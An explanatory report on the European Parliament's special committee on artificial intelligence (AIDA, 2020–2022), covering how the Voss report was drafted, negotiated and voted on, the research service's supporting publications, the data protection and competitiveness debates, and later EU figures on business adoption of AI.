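# The European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence (AIDA, 2020–2022) and the research service's support for it

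## The committee, its report and the votes

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament. From September 2020 to March 2022, its members studied how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the European Union's economy and society. They produced a single long report under the name of Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. The full Parliament adopted it as a resolution on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The resolution makes recommendations to other EU institutions and national governments but has no legal force.

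The Parliament is the EU's directly elected chamber and had 705 members at the time of that vote. Members sit in political groups organised by party family rather than by country. The seven groups were then the European People's Party (EPP, centre-right), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D, centre-left), Renew Europe (liberal), the Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA), the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Identity and Democracy (ID, far right) and The Left. A few "non-attached" members belong to no group.

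Most of the Parliament's detailed work happens in standing committees, where members go through draft laws line by line. Each has a permanent field, such as civil liberties or the internal market. A special committee has one subject and a deadline, and handles no draft laws. In both kinds of committee, one member acts as rapporteur, writing the first version of a text and negotiating the later ones. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them.

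An EU law normally starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then have to agree on a text. Voss's report was an own-initiative report, meaning that the Parliament wrote it without a Commission proposal. The Parliament uses such reports to say what it would like the other institutions to do, but they don't have to act on these requests. The last of the 304 paragraphs in the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) instructs the Parliament's president to forward the resolution to the Council and the Commission.

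### Mandate and members

According to Agence Europe's *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees*, the idea for the committee came from Klaus Welle, the Parliament's secretary-general, and Antonio Tajani, its former president, who first suggested a working group on digital issues and then pushed for three special committees. Manfred Weber, who chaired the EPP group, took up the suggestion and added his own priority, a committee on cancer. The groups were still negotiating in February 2020 and reached agreement on 11 June. Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees* reported that Renew had tried and failed to widen the AI committee's remit to include digital business.

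A week later, on 18 June 2020, the Parliament set the committee up by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* gave it three lines of inquiry:

- the future effect of AI on the EU economy, with a list of thirteen areas running from skills and employment to defence and e-government;
- the difficulties of deploying AI, and what it contributes to business value and growth;
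- the strategies of countries outside the EU.

The committee was to use these to draw up common EU objectives for the medium and long term and a roadmap of the main steps, then pass both to the standing committees responsible. Its starting point was a set of Commission papers from early 2020, including the White Paper on AI.

The committee had 33 members. That number appears in its mandate and in the group leaders' earlier deal, and the Parliament repeated it when the committee first met. It also matches the turnout in the final committee vote, when 33 people voted, including three substitutes.

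That first meeting took place on 23 September 2020. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* records that members elected Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from Renew, as chair by acclamation, with two vice-chairs from the EPP and two from S&D. Tudorache said the committee would look beyond regulation and work on a longer-term plan for AI in Europe.

The committee's initial mandate was twelve months, and Parliament could extend it, according to EU Monitor's *Special committee on artificial intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA)*. Parliament did so, and the committee's term ended on 23 March 2022, exactly eighteen months after its first meeting. Under the original timetable, the committee would have dissolved before Voss published a draft.

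### From draft to final report

Voss's draft, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is a 37-page document dated 2 November 2021. It is among the papers for the committee's meeting of 13 January 2022, when members debated it. Voss's website has a longer version of 55 pages, dated 9 November. Both files have the same document number, which the amendments refer to, so they are procedurally one draft. The longer file may be less edited, since its first line lacks a word that the official version has.

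Members proposed 1,384 amendments by the deadline of noon on 16 December 2021. The Swedish edition of the last batch, the European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021), covers amendments 1109 to 1384 and fills 174 pages. Because a committee cannot sensibly vote on that many amendments one at a time, the rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs negotiate compromise amendments, joint texts that each replace a group of competing ones.

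Bertuzzi (2022) reported in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the news site Euractiv, that progressive groups thought Voss's draft dwelt too much on global competition, and the text went through significant redrafting. Members of the centre and left also insisted on removing Voss's calls to reform the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The list of treaty articles at the top of the document gained Article 16, on data protection, which is a small sign of the same shift. The negotiators also corrected at least one plain error. Voss had put AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at more than €11 billion, "an amount that almost matches China's GDP in 2020". The final report gives the figure as €11 trillion and omits the comparison with China.

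The committee voted on 22 March 2022, in two rounds and almost entirely online. The attendance list in the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022) marks only five members as present in the room, and Voss is not one of them. In the morning the committee adopted every compromise amendment, and the amendments they covered lapsed. In the afternoon it adopted the whole text by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. On 5 April the Parliament tabled the adopted text for plenary as document A9-0088/2022.

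The final report is 65 pages long. After a short introduction come six case studies, which follow the committee's public hearings: health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy and security, competitiveness, the labour market, and the future of democracy. Financial technology and tourism have no case study, although they were among the thirteen areas listed in the mandate, and democracy has one although it was not listed. The third part compares the EU with its main rivals, the United States and China, in regulation, market position and investment. The fourth is the roadmap to 2030 requested in the mandate, with seven headings: the regulatory framework, the digital single market, green digital infrastructure, an "ecosystem of excellence" (skills and research), an "ecosystem of trust" (public services, health and public understanding), industrial strategy, and security.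 The conclusion is titled "an urgent call for action!" An explanatory statement follows the resolution. By the Parliament's practice, this is the rapporteur's own and members do not vote on it, so Voss could be blunter there, writing that "to be a global power means to be a leader in AI".

### How the groups voted, and why

The committee vote was a fairly good predictor of the plenary vote. The plenary figures below come from *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, a page on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles the Parliament's roll-call data. The committee figures come from the minutes of 22 March.

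| Group | Committee, 22 March 2022 | Plenary: for | Plenary: against | Plenary: abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 for | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 6 for | 132 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew | 5 for | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 3 for | 63 | 0 | 2 |
| ECR | 3 abstaining | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| ID | 3 abstaining | 22 | 2 | 34 |
| The Left | 2 against | 0 | 26 | 8 |
| Non-attached | 2 for | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 25 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining | 495 | 34 | 102 |

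Four groups that disagree on many issues all voted yes, but their statements show that they were voting for somewhat different things. IEU Monitoring (2022), a service that republishes EU press material, collected the statements of 22 March. Voss, for the EPP, wanted a legal framework that leaves room for innovation, along with "maximum investment" and a single market with clear standards. Andrus Ansip, Renew's shadow rapporteur, called the report a good vision paper. Svenja Hahn, Renew's coordinator on the committee, said that the Parliament had for the first time defined its vision of AI's role in society.

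In the statements that IEU Monitoring (2022) gathered on the day of the plenary vote, Brando Benifei said that the S&D group was determined to avoid "turning Europe into a surveillance society". Ibán García del Blanco, the group's spokesperson on the committee, called the report very balanced, while arguing that employers should not be allowed to watch their workers with AI. For the Greens, Damian Boeselager told Bertuzzi that the gain was strong language on giving researchers, start-ups and small firms access to data and the AI economy, so that the concentration of today's data market would not carry over into AI.

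The ECR abstained for a reason that mirrors the progressive complaint about the draft. Geert Bourgeois, its shadow rapporteur, called the adopted report a critical missed opportunity. He said it should have told the EU to wake up, but that this message was "lost in compromises that have no clear direction". He blamed the left's aversion to talk of competitiveness. Voss thus seems to have lost the ECR's support through the redrafting that kept S&D and the Greens on board. In numbers it was a good trade, since S&D and the Greens brought 195 plenary votes and the ECR had 54 members voting.

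The objections of ID and The Left are easier to read from what they tried to change than from anything their members told the press. ID put forward seven amendments for the plenary under the names of Jordan Bardella, Christine Anderson and Alessandra Basso, the same three members who had abstained in committee. In the Swedish edition, European Parliament (2022), the group wanted the resolution to:

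- describe AI surveillance as a threat to national sovereignty as well as to fundamental rights;
- rule out any online content filtering that limits free expression;
- replace a common European data space with a "competitive and secure" European data infrastructure;
- drop the word "borderless" from a passage on digital public services;
- place military AI under temporary rules that would not restrict in advance what the EU can develop, alongside global talks on controlling AI weapons.

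Most of this is about sovereignty and speech, with little about AI itself. The group then split in plenary, and 22 of its members voted for the report.

The Left asked for split votes, in which the chamber votes separately on parts of a paragraph, so that a majority can strike out a clause and keep the rest. The results of the day's votes, European Parliament (2022), show that it singled out a line calling China's activity on technical standards a challenge for the EU, support for regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new AI systems before they reach the market), the protection of trade secrets, and praise for the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for transatlantic cooperation. A request does not prove how a group voted on each part, but these choices suggest that The Left disliked the report's general friendliness to business and alignment with the United States, rather than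 any single provision.

### What the plenary changed

Voss opened the debate on the morning of 3 May, and Margrethe Vestager spoke for the Commission. The vote, held that afternoon, required only a simple majority. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) list the adopted resolution as P9_TA(2022)0140.

The chamber voted on amendments first, but these seem not to have changed the substance of the committee's text. The European Parliament's summary of the adopted resolution, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), follows the committee's opening and closing paragraphs closely, often in the same words. It does not include ID's additions on national sovereignty and military rules, but it does include two phrases that members had singled out for split votes: the target of 5G networks in all urban areas by 2030, which the Greens had wanted to vote on separately, and the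 priority for research funding on "sustainable and socially responsible AI". Smaller deletions remain possible, because a summary of a few pages would not show the loss of a half-sentence on patents or trade secrets.

### Beside the AI Act

In April 2021, seven months after AIDA first met, the Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law on the same subject. The proposal went to two standing committees, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), and AIDA had no vote on it. Several parliamentary officials told Bertuzzi that nobody should exaggerate the link between the report and the law, because an own-initiative report sends a political message and the negotiations on the law would be much tougher. Colleagues nevertheless accused Voss of trying to connect the two. Voss got wording on the risk-based approach (legal duties that depend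 on how much harm a use of AI could do), sandboxes and police use of AI into the report. The report left out facial recognition, the most contentious question in the law.

AIDA and the Parliament's work on the AI Act overlapped more in people than in procedure. The Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Benifei for IMCO and Tudorache for LIBE, had both sat on AIDA and voted for its report. In May 2022 the Parliament expected IMCO and LIBE to vote on the Act that September. They voted on 11 May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), more than a year after AIDA had ceased to exist.

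## What the research service supplied and how it summarised the work

AIDA's members could draw on three kinds of background material, each from a different office in the Parliament. Staff at the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the in-house research body, write for all members and the public, whether or not a committee has asked. The policy departments, separate units in the Directorate-General for Internal Policies (DG IPOL), commission studies when a committee requests them, usually from outside experts. AIDA's own secretariat, also in DG IPOL, produced working papers that summarised the committee's hearings.

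EPRS produced only some of the material that carries the European Parliament's name, though it is easily credited with more. The Parliament's final report cites 32 such documents in the "having regard to" lines before paragraph 1. Of these, 15 are listed under EPRS and 11 under DG IPOL, and the other 6 are AIDA working papers.

### Working papers and commissioned studies

The six working papers date from February to June 2021 and match the report's six case studies one for one. The committee also produced papers that the report does not cite, such as the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI, Agriculture and Food Security'* (2021). This paper follows a hearing on 14 June 2021, held jointly with the agriculture committee, at which eight experts spoke on two panels. The secretariat summarised each speaker's remarks, and then six of the seven political groups (all but the ECR) each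 added a statement. According to a disclaimer, the secretariat did not endorse these statements.

The agriculture paper records a disagreement over whether AI would help farming. Rian Wanstreet, a researcher at the University of Washington, told the hearing that AI was the wrong technology to rely on for food security, and doubted that it would raise production or cut emissions. The Greens wrote that adding AI to the current farming model would worsen biodiversity loss. The EPP expected AI to help farmers produce more at lower cost. In paragraph 43 of the final report, members wrote that AI "can have a transformative role" in farming and help cut pesticide and water use. They asked for deployment guidelines but did not mention Wanstreet's more basic doubt.

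Eight of the 11 DG IPOL studies appeared between May and July 2021, on subjects close to AIDA's own, such as the Green Deal, working conditions and AI in foreign policy. The timing suggests that AIDA asked for them. At least one study, *Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (Eager, Whittle and colleagues, 2020), was instead written for the Parliament's industry committee in June 2020, three months before AIDA first met.

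That older study is nevertheless the only one from a policy department that the final report cites in a numbered footnote, for the claim that AI could reduce global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 4% by 2030. Voss's draft had also cited it for a forecast that AI would raise labour productivity by 11–37% by 2035, but members dropped that forecast. The next footnote cites AIDA's working paper on the Green Deal, which is a summary of a hearing, for an estimate that digital technology could cut ten times more greenhouse gas than it emits.

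### The EPRS publications

The table sorts the 15 items under EPRS by subject and date, divided at September 2020, when AIDA first met.

| Subject | Up to September 2020 | From December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Introduction to AI (January 2018); how AI works (June 2020) | Metaphors for AI (June 2021) |
| Ethics and Commission policy | Ethics (March 2020); the White Paper (April 2020); an EU ethics framework (September 2020) | None |
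| Data protection and liability | GDPR (June 2020); civil liability (September 2020) | None |
| Policing and disinformation | Law enforcement (July 2020) | Deepfakes (July 2021); facial recognition (September 2021) |
| Work | None | Surveillance and data rights at work (December 2020); the future of work (February 2021) |
| Finance | None | Automated investment advice (June 2021) |
| China | None | China's AI ambitions (September 2021) |

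Eight of the 15 therefore date from September 2020 or earlier, and AIDA cannot have commissioned them. The oldest is a short briefing, although the resolution calls it a study. The library listing *Artificial Intelligence*, from European Sources Online, dates it to January 2018, more than two years before anyone proposed the committee.

Some of the early items had other clients. Boucher (2020) wrote *Artificial intelligence* for the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a group of members who oversee research on new technologies. It aims to explain current and speculative AI techniques, and possible responses to them, in accessible terms. The two studies of September 2020 were probably background for the resolutions on AI ethics and civil liability that the Parliament adopted that October, since they share the resolutions' subjects and most of their titles. One of the studies,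 *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020), argued that the EU could become a global standard-setter in AI ethics and that common legislation could boost its internal market.

EPRS staff had the new committee in mind even when they had not written for it. Eight days after the vote to create AIDA, Boucher (2020) mentioned the vote in *New STOA study on artificial intelligence* and called the study timely. That November, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *What is the European Parliament's position on artificial intelligence* (2020) went through the October resolutions and then described the committee's task.

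EPRS also seems to have compiled a reading list. Scheuren's *Global challenges of AI, a perspective from AIDA*, a page of links that a committee official gave out after a talk, links to a file of recent Parliament publications on AI. The file is in an EPRS folder and has "AIDA_2020" in its name. A separate catalogue by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) includes studies, briefings and a podcast from 2019. A sorted collection of existing work may have been more useful to a committee starting from nothing in September 2020 than a new study that arrived a year later.

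Two of the 15 items are probably not EPRS work, although both the draft and the final report list them under EPRS. *Artificial Intelligence and Law enforcement* and *Robo-advisors* appear to be policy department studies, the first for the civil liberties committee and the second for the economic affairs committee. Moving them would leave each service with 13 items. Of the remaining EPRS items, seven date from September 2020 or earlier and six from later.

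Judging by their titles, none of the EPRS items on the list is about health or the Green Deal, the subjects of the first two case studies. A DG IPOL study covers the Green Deal, but the only in-house document devoted to health is the committee's own working paper.

### What the citations can show

A line in the opening citations gives a document's title and date. This shows that whoever compiled the list knew of the document, but doesn't connect it to any claim in the text. The EPRS part of the list hardly changed during the negotiations. Voss's draft had 14 of the 15 items, and the final report added only the study on deepfakes.

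Numbered footnotes are better evidence because each supports a particular statement. None of the 44 in the final report cites a European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) publication. The official draft had two such footnotes, both to the March 2020 EPRS study *The ethics of artificial intelligence*. Voss cited it once to support a warning that AI's impact on warfare could rival that of nuclear weapons, and once to support a statement that overuse of AI had been a major factor in several aircraft crashes. Members removed both statements along with their footnotes.

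EPRS may have influenced the report more than the footnotes show. Only five of the 44 footnotes cite research of any kind, even counting the hearing summary, so little of anyone's research is visible in the body of the report. Part of the paragraph that mentioned the aircraft crashes survived, and members still warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and lose the chance to practise their skills. This warning may draw on the ethics study, but the final text does not show whether it does.

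Members wrote in the conclusion that the EU "needs to act as a global standard-setter on AI", which is close to what Evas had argued. But the idea was common in Brussels by then, and they could have taken it from the Commission or from each other instead. EPRS seems to have given members a shared stock of explanations and legal analysis, but it isn't clear from the documents how much of it they used.

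### The *At a glance* note

EPRS also summarised AIDA's work for other members and the public in an *At a glance* note, a very short format. The blog version is about 500 words long. *Investigation into the potential of artificial intelligence in the digital age* (Niestadt, 2022) opens with AI's possible benefits for farming, the climate and transport, then turns to opaque decisions, discrimination and intrusion into private life. The blog version appeared on 23 March 2022, a day after the committee adopted its report, but describes the vote as still to come. Niestadt was summarising Voss's draft and the debate of January 2022.

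Niestadt's account of the committee itself is mostly sound. She gives its tasks, its chair and the subjects of some hearings and workshops, and refers readers to the working papers for the groups' positions. However, she counts 34 full members, where the mandate provided for 33. She also describes a twelve-month mandate without mentioning the extension, so her account doesn't explain why the committee was still voting six months after that period ended.

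Her summary of the draft makes four main points:

- AI could improve almost every area of life and raise productivity, innovation and growth.
- The EU should not regulate AI as a technology, and any regulation should depend solely on the risk of a particular use.
- The EU is falling behind and must become an AI leader and set global standards if it wants to stay competitive.
- AI raises ethical questions and concerns about fundamental rights.

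Each point has a basis in Voss's text, and the second is almost a quotation. The second point was out of date by the time the blog version appeared, because the committee had softened the original sentence before adopting it.

Niestadt reports that some members in the January debate stressed the risk of discrimination and the importance of using both private and public money to develop AI. Members also disagreed about whether future AI regulation should affect the GDPR. She doesn't say which groups took which side. The note ends by relating the report to the AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council were then discussing.

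Niestadt's 500-word summary had to leave out most of the 37-page draft, but some of the omissions are large. She does not cover who should pay when AI causes harm, to which Voss had given several paragraphs, or autonomous weapons, which had one. She reports that Europe is behind but gives no investment figures to show by how much. She also omits the dispute over the draft's tone. Voss had written of a "fight for survival" and warned that the EU could become a "digital colony" of China, the US and other states. In the note, this becomes a warning that the EU is falling behind in the global tech race.

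The note is neutral in its wording. Niestadt attributes the main claims to the draft and takes no side on the GDPR. But her selection of material makes the draft look more balanced than it was. She gives ethical and rights concerns about as much weight as the economic case, and leaves out Voss's view that the vast majority of AI systems were "almost or even completely risk-free". Someone who had read only the note would struggle to understand why progressive members wanted so much of the text rewritten.

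EPRS does not seem to have published a second note for the plenary vote in May. The summary in the European Parliament's legislative database is a better source for a short official account of what the Parliament adopted.

### Data protection, from study to resolution

Data protection is the best subject for comparing the research with the outcome because EPRS had published a study on it, members argued over it, and the text changed a lot.

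The conflict comes from how machine learning works. Under the GDPR, an organisation should collect personal data for a stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one (purpose limitation), collect no more than that purpose requires (data minimisation), and tell people what it is doing with their data. Developers of machine-learning systems often want large amounts of data that somebody else collected for another reason, and they may not know in advance what the system will find in it.

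EPRS's study on the GDPR and AI came out on 25 June 2020, a week after the Parliament voted to create AIDA. According to IFLR's *European Parliament Think Tank*, a law firm's summary, STOA requested the study and an EPRS unit managed it. The study examined the GDPR provisions relevant to AI and proposed ways to interpret, apply and develop the data protection principles so that they fit AI and big data. It advised organisations to take a responsible, risk-based approach and called for clear guidance from the Commission, the regulators or both. The summary includes no call to replace the existing principles.

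Voss went further in the longer European Parliament draft on his website, where he called for a "limited revision of the GDPR" that would drop or redefine several of the law's central ideas, including purpose limitation and informed consent. He wanted to replace data minimisation with "data sovereignty", under which users would decide how others may use their data. He also wanted the law to state that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other rights, such as the freedom to conduct a business.

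The data section of the official draft is a single paragraph that does not include the call for revision. But Voss's complaints about the GDPR are spread through the rest of the draft, and members reworked the four main ones.

| Subject | Official draft, November 2021 | Final report, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Health research | The GDPR's extra steps and consent rules cause lengthy delays | Uniform application of the GDPR would help with problems that cause delays "in some cases" |
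| AI developers | Autonomous AI is at odds with several GDPR principles | More consistent interpretation by national authorities would be useful |
| Bias | Overly strict data protection can leave too little training data | Too little data can cause bias, with no mention of data protection |
| Global competition | EU developers struggle with strict data protection rules | EU developers lack data because the digital single market is incomplete |

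Where Voss had blamed the law, the negotiators consistently blamed uneven application or an unfinished market, or dropped the explanation. Niestadt reported the same disagreement from the January debate.

The resulting requests are in paragraphs 153 to 156. Members called for the GDPR to be implemented uniformly across the EU through quicker use of its consistency mechanism, which national authorities use to coordinate their decisions. They wanted those authorities to have more resources and technical expertise. They also noted that researchers and companies often find it safest not to share datasets, because they can't be sure the data is anonymous enough.

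To deal with that uncertainty, members asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, for guidelines on specific uses and a checklist of what counts as sufficient anonymisation. They acknowledged that a checklist would not solve the problem completely, since experiments had shown that AI systems can re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. They also asked the board for more guidance on processing personal data outside the EU. Elsewhere in the report, they made a similar request for guidance on health data.

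All this is close to the EPRS study's advice to keep the principles and explain better how to apply them, but the similarity doesn't show that the study caused the change. Voss's longer draft, which called for revising the GDPR, lists the study in its opening citations, as does the text from four months later, which has no such call. Bertuzzi's account of the negotiations gives a simpler explanation, that members of the centre and left insisted on removing the calls for reform. Voss needed their votes, though the study may have given them arguments.

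Voss does not seem to have been persuaded. In his explanatory statement he wrote, without naming the GDPR, that current frameworks don't provide timely enough access to data and need to be "revised and extended".

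## Competitiveness: the case that Europe was falling behind

Voss's complaints about data protection were part of a larger argument that Europe was losing ground in AI. When he presented his draft on 9 November 2021, he pointed to Chinese and American investments and warned that EU companies would be "sidelined", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft 'Voss' report presented to European Parliament*.

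The European Parliament's final report never defines competitiveness. Members used the word for four different things: how much money goes into AI, how many businesses use it, how strong European companies are in the market, and whether the EU can set standards that others follow. Their argument, mostly in the opening paragraphs, runs as follows:

1. AI will bring wealth and power to the economies that develop and adopt it.
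2. The EU develops and invests far less than the United States and China.
3. Whoever leads in the technology will also write the rules for it.
4. The EU must therefore act fast or follow other people's standards, at a cost to its economy, political stability and fundamental rights.

Members counted adopters among the winners, so a country could presumably gain a good deal from AI that it buys abroad. But they argued that the largest technology companies keep most of the value, and that many of these companies are based outside the EU while profiting from data on European customers.

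The claim that technological leaders write the rules is the weakest part of the argument, because members themselves said the EU led in regulation despite trailing in the market. The claim is more convincing for technical standards, the detailed specifications that experts negotiate in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A region with few AI companies has fewer experts to send. Voss noted in his draft that Chinese nationals had taken leading positions in the three largest of these bodies. Members dropped that point but kept a warning about the agreements on standards and cooperation that China had signed with 52 countries.

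### The figures

Most of the dated figures in the final report are from 2018 to 2020.

| Measure | Date | EU | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies among the top 200 in digital business | Not given | 8 | Not given |
| Yearly equity investment in AI and blockchain | Not given | About €1.75 billion, or 7% of €25 billion | More than 80% between them |
| Venture capital and private equity | 2019 | €2.8 billion | US €12.6 billion, China €4.9 billion |
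| Yearly public investment in AI | 2018 for the EU | €1 billion | US €5.1 billion, China up to €6.8 billion |
| Research and development, share of GDP | 2020 | 2.32% | US 3.08% |
| Firms with at least 10 employees using AI | 2020 | 7% | Not given |
| People able to connect to a 5G network | Not given | 25% | US 76% |

Europe did better in research. Members credited it with 26% of high-value publications on AI, but only 4 of the top 30 patent applicants and 7% of the businesses that file AI patents. This supports the common view that Europe struggles to turn research into products.

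The count of top companies has no source, and it covers digital companies in general rather than AI companies. Members also added a caution, absent from Voss's draft, that technology companies are hard to assign to one country when they have customers, shareholders and staff in many.

The two figures for private investment are inconsistent. Venture capital is a kind of equity investment, so the EU's equity total should be at least as large as its total for venture capital and private equity, but it is about €1 billion smaller. The numbers presumably come from different studies or years. The EU is well behind on both measures, with 7% of the total on one and about 14% of the three powers' combined investment on the other.

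Paragraph 112, on public money, is harder to interpret. Members used a Deutsche Bank paper of March 2020 to compare Europe's €1 billion of public money for 2018 with the larger American and Chinese sums. They also wrote that the EU "invested between EUR 7.9 and 9 billion in AI" in 2019, 39% more than the year before. That growth rate implies a 2018 total of roughly €5.7 to €6.5 billion, around six times the public figure for that year.

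Members did not say who spent the larger sum. It probably combines public and private spending, including companies' spending on their own staff, data and equipment, which equity figures leave out. Members gave no comparable figures for the United States or China, so the paragraph shows that European spending was growing quickly but not whether the gap was closing. They also cited a European Investment Bank estimate that the EU was underinvesting in AI and blockchain by €5–10 billion a year.

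They asserted that Europe lagged in business use of AI but gave no figure for the US or China. The 7% figure shows that few European firms used AI in 2020, but it doesn't show that more American or Chinese firms did.

The European Parliament's draft had more detailed evidence about companies, and some of it undercut Voss's conclusion. He counted four EU companies and three Chinese ones among the world's 100 leading AI companies. The EU had 22% of AI start-ups, against 40% for the US and 11% for China. EU firms had bought 30 AI companies in 2020, and Chinese firms three. On these measures, the EU was far behind the US but ahead of China. Voss nevertheless wrote that it was behind both in "virtually every category". Members weakened the claim to "many categories" but also removed the numbers.

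### The objection to the race

According to Bertuzzi, the progressive groups complained that the draft dwelt on a contest in which the EU was inevitably falling behind. There is a good argument for their complaint. A hospital that diagnoses cancer earlier with AI helps its patients whether or not Europe is ahead of China, and a report about a race can easily miss such benefits. Voss also made an argument aimed at the left, that Europe's high wages and generous welfare systems depend on competing with the rest of the world, but members deleted it.

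The redrafting changed the opening paragraphs most. Members changed "global tech race" to "global competition" and removed "fight for survival" and "digital colony". They kept a warning that the EU would have to follow rules set by others. Voss had blamed authoritarian states for using digital tools to manipulate people, and members added "some corporate actors" to those he blamed.

Members also changed the explanation for the count of eight top companies. Voss had blamed the EU's failure to commercialise its own inventions, which let foreign corporations take its best ideas and talent. Members blamed network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and the resulting market concentration. The count, first used to argue for catching up, now supported a case for stronger competition law.

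The goal also became more modest. Voss had written that the EU was "on the losing side" and far from becoming a global leader in AI, whereas members wrote that it was far from becoming competitive. He concluded by calling on the EU to become a global leader. Members instead called on it to act as a global standard-setter, though they left "becoming a global leader" in the title of the roadmap. The progressive groups changed the tone and some of the reasoning, but kept the central claim that the EU had fallen behind and could fall further.

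The draft's stronger language stayed in use after members had softened the text. On the day of the committee vote, Renew Europe (2022) still described a "global tech race", although its members had voted for the milder version. Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss' report adopted in European Parliament committee* quoted the "losing side" passage as if it were still in the text. It also repeated the draft's figures for private investment in 2018 (€3.4 billion in the EU, €31 billion in the US and €21 billion in China), which members had removed. After the plenary vote, The Brussels Times' *The EU is losing the AI race, says report adopted by MEPs* attributed the "digital colony" warning to the adopted report.

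The phrase has since returned in a different debate, over technological sovereignty. Agence Europe's *MEPs oust far-right from final report on technological sovereignty* describes how the EPP, S&D, Renew and the Greens jointly rewrote a report on the subject by Sarah Knafo, a far-right French member, in June 2025. The industry committee adopted their version by 63 votes to 5. In January 2026 Renew Europe (2026) quoted its negotiator, Michał Kobosko, who warned that without action to reduce dependence on foreign technology "we run the risk of becoming a digital colony". The wording was Kobosko's own, but S&D and the Greens had supported a text that reflected much the same concern.

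### Causes and remedies

Members gave several reasons for the lag, and the roadmap has proposals for each.

| Cause | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| A fragmented market, with 27 national AI strategies | Pass new digital laws only as regulations, which apply directly in every country; align the national strategies; make it easier to raise capital across borders |
| Overlapping and unclear laws | Review existing laws before proposing new ones; check each proposal for conflicts; let companies test products under supervision |
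| Scarce data, with most non-personal data unused | Create common European data spaces; agree technical standards for sharing; open up government data, ideally free of charge |
| Scarce skills, with 7.8 million IT specialists in 2019 and a projected need for 20 million | Teach AI and digital skills from primary school onwards; pay researchers competitively; recruit more specialists from abroad |
| Dominant platforms that buy up promising start-ups | Reform competition law; give the authorities more money and technical staff; examine takeovers more closely |
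| Too little investment | Expand EU research programmes; improve access to risk capital; open public contracts to small firms |

The remedies match the causes, but few specify an amount of money. Voss had wanted public and private investment to reach at least €20–25 billion a year, roughly two to three times the total that the final report gives for 2019. He had also wanted about €1 billion a year for ten years for an "AI lighthouse", a single pioneering research centre. Members replaced the investment target with a request that countries spend "a higher proportion of their GDP" on digital research. They asked for several lighthouses built on existing regional centres, which should be "sufficiently funded".

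Without amounts, nobody can check whether governments did what the Parliament asked. Members had some reason to be cautious, since they warned that excessive, undirected spending on complex technologies can waste capital. But the final report is almost as urgent as the draft, even though it leaves out many of the draft's spending amounts.

A more basic difficulty, which members acknowledged in paragraph 120, is that the EU lacks the legal power to enact the whole roadmap. National governments make most decisions about education and national research budgets, for example. Members therefore recommended high-level talks to coordinate national efforts. As a precedent, they cited the Lisbon agenda of 2000, a ten-year plan to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge economy. They credited it with keeping up pressure for reform "despite the criticism".

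It is an awkward example because the EU had still not met one of the plan's best-known goals, spending 3% of GDP on research and development. The target dates from the Lisbon period, but members recorded that spending was only 2.32% in 2020, after two decades of coordination and political pressure.

### Rules as a burden and as an advantage

Members blamed Europe's lag partly on regulation, citing bureaucratic hurdles and legal uncertainty. But they also wrote that the world's first legal framework for AI could give the EU a "first-mover advantage" in setting international standards.

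In his draft, Voss called this the "Brussels effect". Foreign companies adopt the EU's rules to get access to its large market, and may find it simpler to follow the same rules everywhere. His example was the GDPR, which he otherwise blamed for holding European developers back. Members dropped the term but kept most of the reasoning.

The two positions can be consistent, because a company selling in several countries would rather follow one European law than 27 national ones, so a new EU law can reduce the total burden. Members made this argument and added that customers would come to prefer products they could trust.

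However, the benefits and the costs may go to different people. If other governments copy EU law, EU lawmakers gain influence. European companies gain only if they already know rules that their foreign rivals must still learn, and a large American company can afford to learn them. Members recognised that small European firms often can't afford big legal teams. They asked for free standards, clearer guidance and less paperwork for these firms, but did not estimate what compliance would cost.

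They also offered little evidence that other countries would follow the EU. They expected the US approach to remain market-driven and described China as exporting AI built on its own standards. If both claims were right, the first-mover advantage would depend on smaller partners following the EU, or on foreign companies choosing to apply EU rules outside Europe.

### Adoption and investment since 2022

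The report's figure for business use of AI is the easiest to update, because Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, repeats its survey. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports that 7.7% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

Adoption thus barely changed in the first two years of the series and more than doubled in the next two. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, which 11.8% of firms did, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The timing and the type of use suggest that better language models did more to spread AI than anything in the roadmap.

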